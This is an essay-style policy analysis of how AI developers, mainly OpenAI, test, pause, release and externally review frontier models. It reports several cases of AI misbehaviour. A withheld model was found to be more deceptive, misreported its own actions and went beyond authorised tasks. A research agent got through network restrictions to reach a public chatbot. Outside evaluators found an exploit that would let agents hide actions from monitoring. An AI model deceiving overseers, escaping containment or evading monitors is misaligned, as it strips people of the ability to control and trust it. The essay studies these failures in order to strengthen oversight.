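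卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the review procedure. Another member of the team looks for weaknesses in the safety case, independently estimates the risk, and presents both in a dissent report. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. New information that might invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, triggers a plan to pause every affected run.

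The veto puts the burden of persuasion on the people who want to train the model, because they have to convince every reviewer. The people who write safety cases usually want to proceed, and the dissent report guards against this weakness. But the dissenter and the reviewers also work for OpenAI, and they may share the training team's blind spots.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that OpenAI's guidelines cover reinforcement learning, not deployment inside or outside the company. Under the guidelines, developers should track how often models notice that they are being tested, and set levels at which work must stop.

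OpenAI uses a simpler burden-of-proof rule for alarms. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), staff who receive an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary have 30 minutes to show that it is false. If they cannot, the company expects them to pause the activity. A short pause does much less harm than an agent loose on the internet, so little evidence is needed to justify one.

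### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI also put the burden on itself when it decided whether to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its most capable public model. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the company dropped the October release after internal tests showed that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

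Failing OpenAI's own tests was enough for the company to hold the model back, and nobody outside had to prove that it would hurt anyone. The decision is more believable than a clearance would have been, because it went against the company's commercial interest. But it doesn't show how well the tests catch faulty models. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how many faulty models had passed.

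The accounts of the decision give no failure rates or numerical threshold, so an outsider cannot say how far the model fell short. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reports that OpenAI hopes to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning and use it for later versions of GPT-6. If one of those versions passes, customers will need to know whether it met the same threshold and whether the failed tests guided the extra training.

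Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had improved on "laziness", a tendency to give up when a task becomes hard. Jain described a choice between making a model more persistent and preventing unauthorised behaviour. Fixing one behaviour can therefore worsen another, and a developer that only has to prove that the fix worked could miss this.

### Resuming training after the September pause

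OpenAI paused and later resumed training after an incident with another model. On 20 September 2026, a research agent that was supposed to work offline got through a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

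OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, and announced this on 23 October. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI had barred internet access and directed teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed.

This evidence supports a claim about containment but does not show that the models had lost the disposition to get around restrictions. OpenAI does not rely on their having lost it. It says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it depends heavily on restricting what models can reach. In the terms used for other repairs, OpenAI suppressed the behaviour. That may justify training in a sealed system, but it would not justify giving the same model internet access.

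### Who checks the developer

In most of these cases the developer made the repair, chose the test, ran it and judged the result. Internal committees provide some separation. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group may review decisions and a committee of its foundation's board oversees them. The LessWrong post *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* describes similar bodies at other developers. Anthropic could escalate high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Google DeepMind had safety councils. In 2025 Anthropic's policy also committed it to developing an "affirmative case" about the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals.

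An insider's clean result can be weaker evidence even if nobody lies, because outsiders may not know how many failed attempts came before it.

The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a review by two non-profit evaluators, METR and Redwood Research. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, OpenAI gave one researcher from each organisation access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. The researchers worked under escort on devices that never left the building. They found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, and a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to act with their users' full permissions.

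OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI said it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood said they had not verified the fixes.

The review therefore gives good evidence that the faults existed and much weaker evidence that they have been fixed. The evaluators could try the same exploits again, then look for close variants that a narrow patch might have missed. That should take less work than the original search, since they already know where to look. A contract for an outside review should include this retest and give the evaluators the right to say publicly that a repair remains unverified.

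The same problem affects OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to help decide when a model has crossed a capability limit. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company's published values come from its own internal code and that third parties cannot verify them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits. Mowshowitz says that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. That body might enforce the limits, but it would be judging the companies that founded it.

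A reviewer paid by the developer also has a conflict of interest, as did the one Meta proposed and paid in its housing settlement. A regulator could instead choose the reviewer and bill the developer. But independent officials may also misplace the cut-off. They may take the blame for every harmful system they clear and hear little about the useful ones they block, so they may set it too low, just as a developer may set it too high.

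One way to limit both biases is to have different parties make the estimate and the decision. An outside tester keeps the final test cases, sees how many attempts the developer made, and reports how likely it is that the behaviour persists. A public body accountable for both kinds of loss sets the cut-off before the test and says which party loses if the result is inconclusive. The developer still makes the repair and supplies the evidence, but doesn't decide whether that evidence is sufficient.
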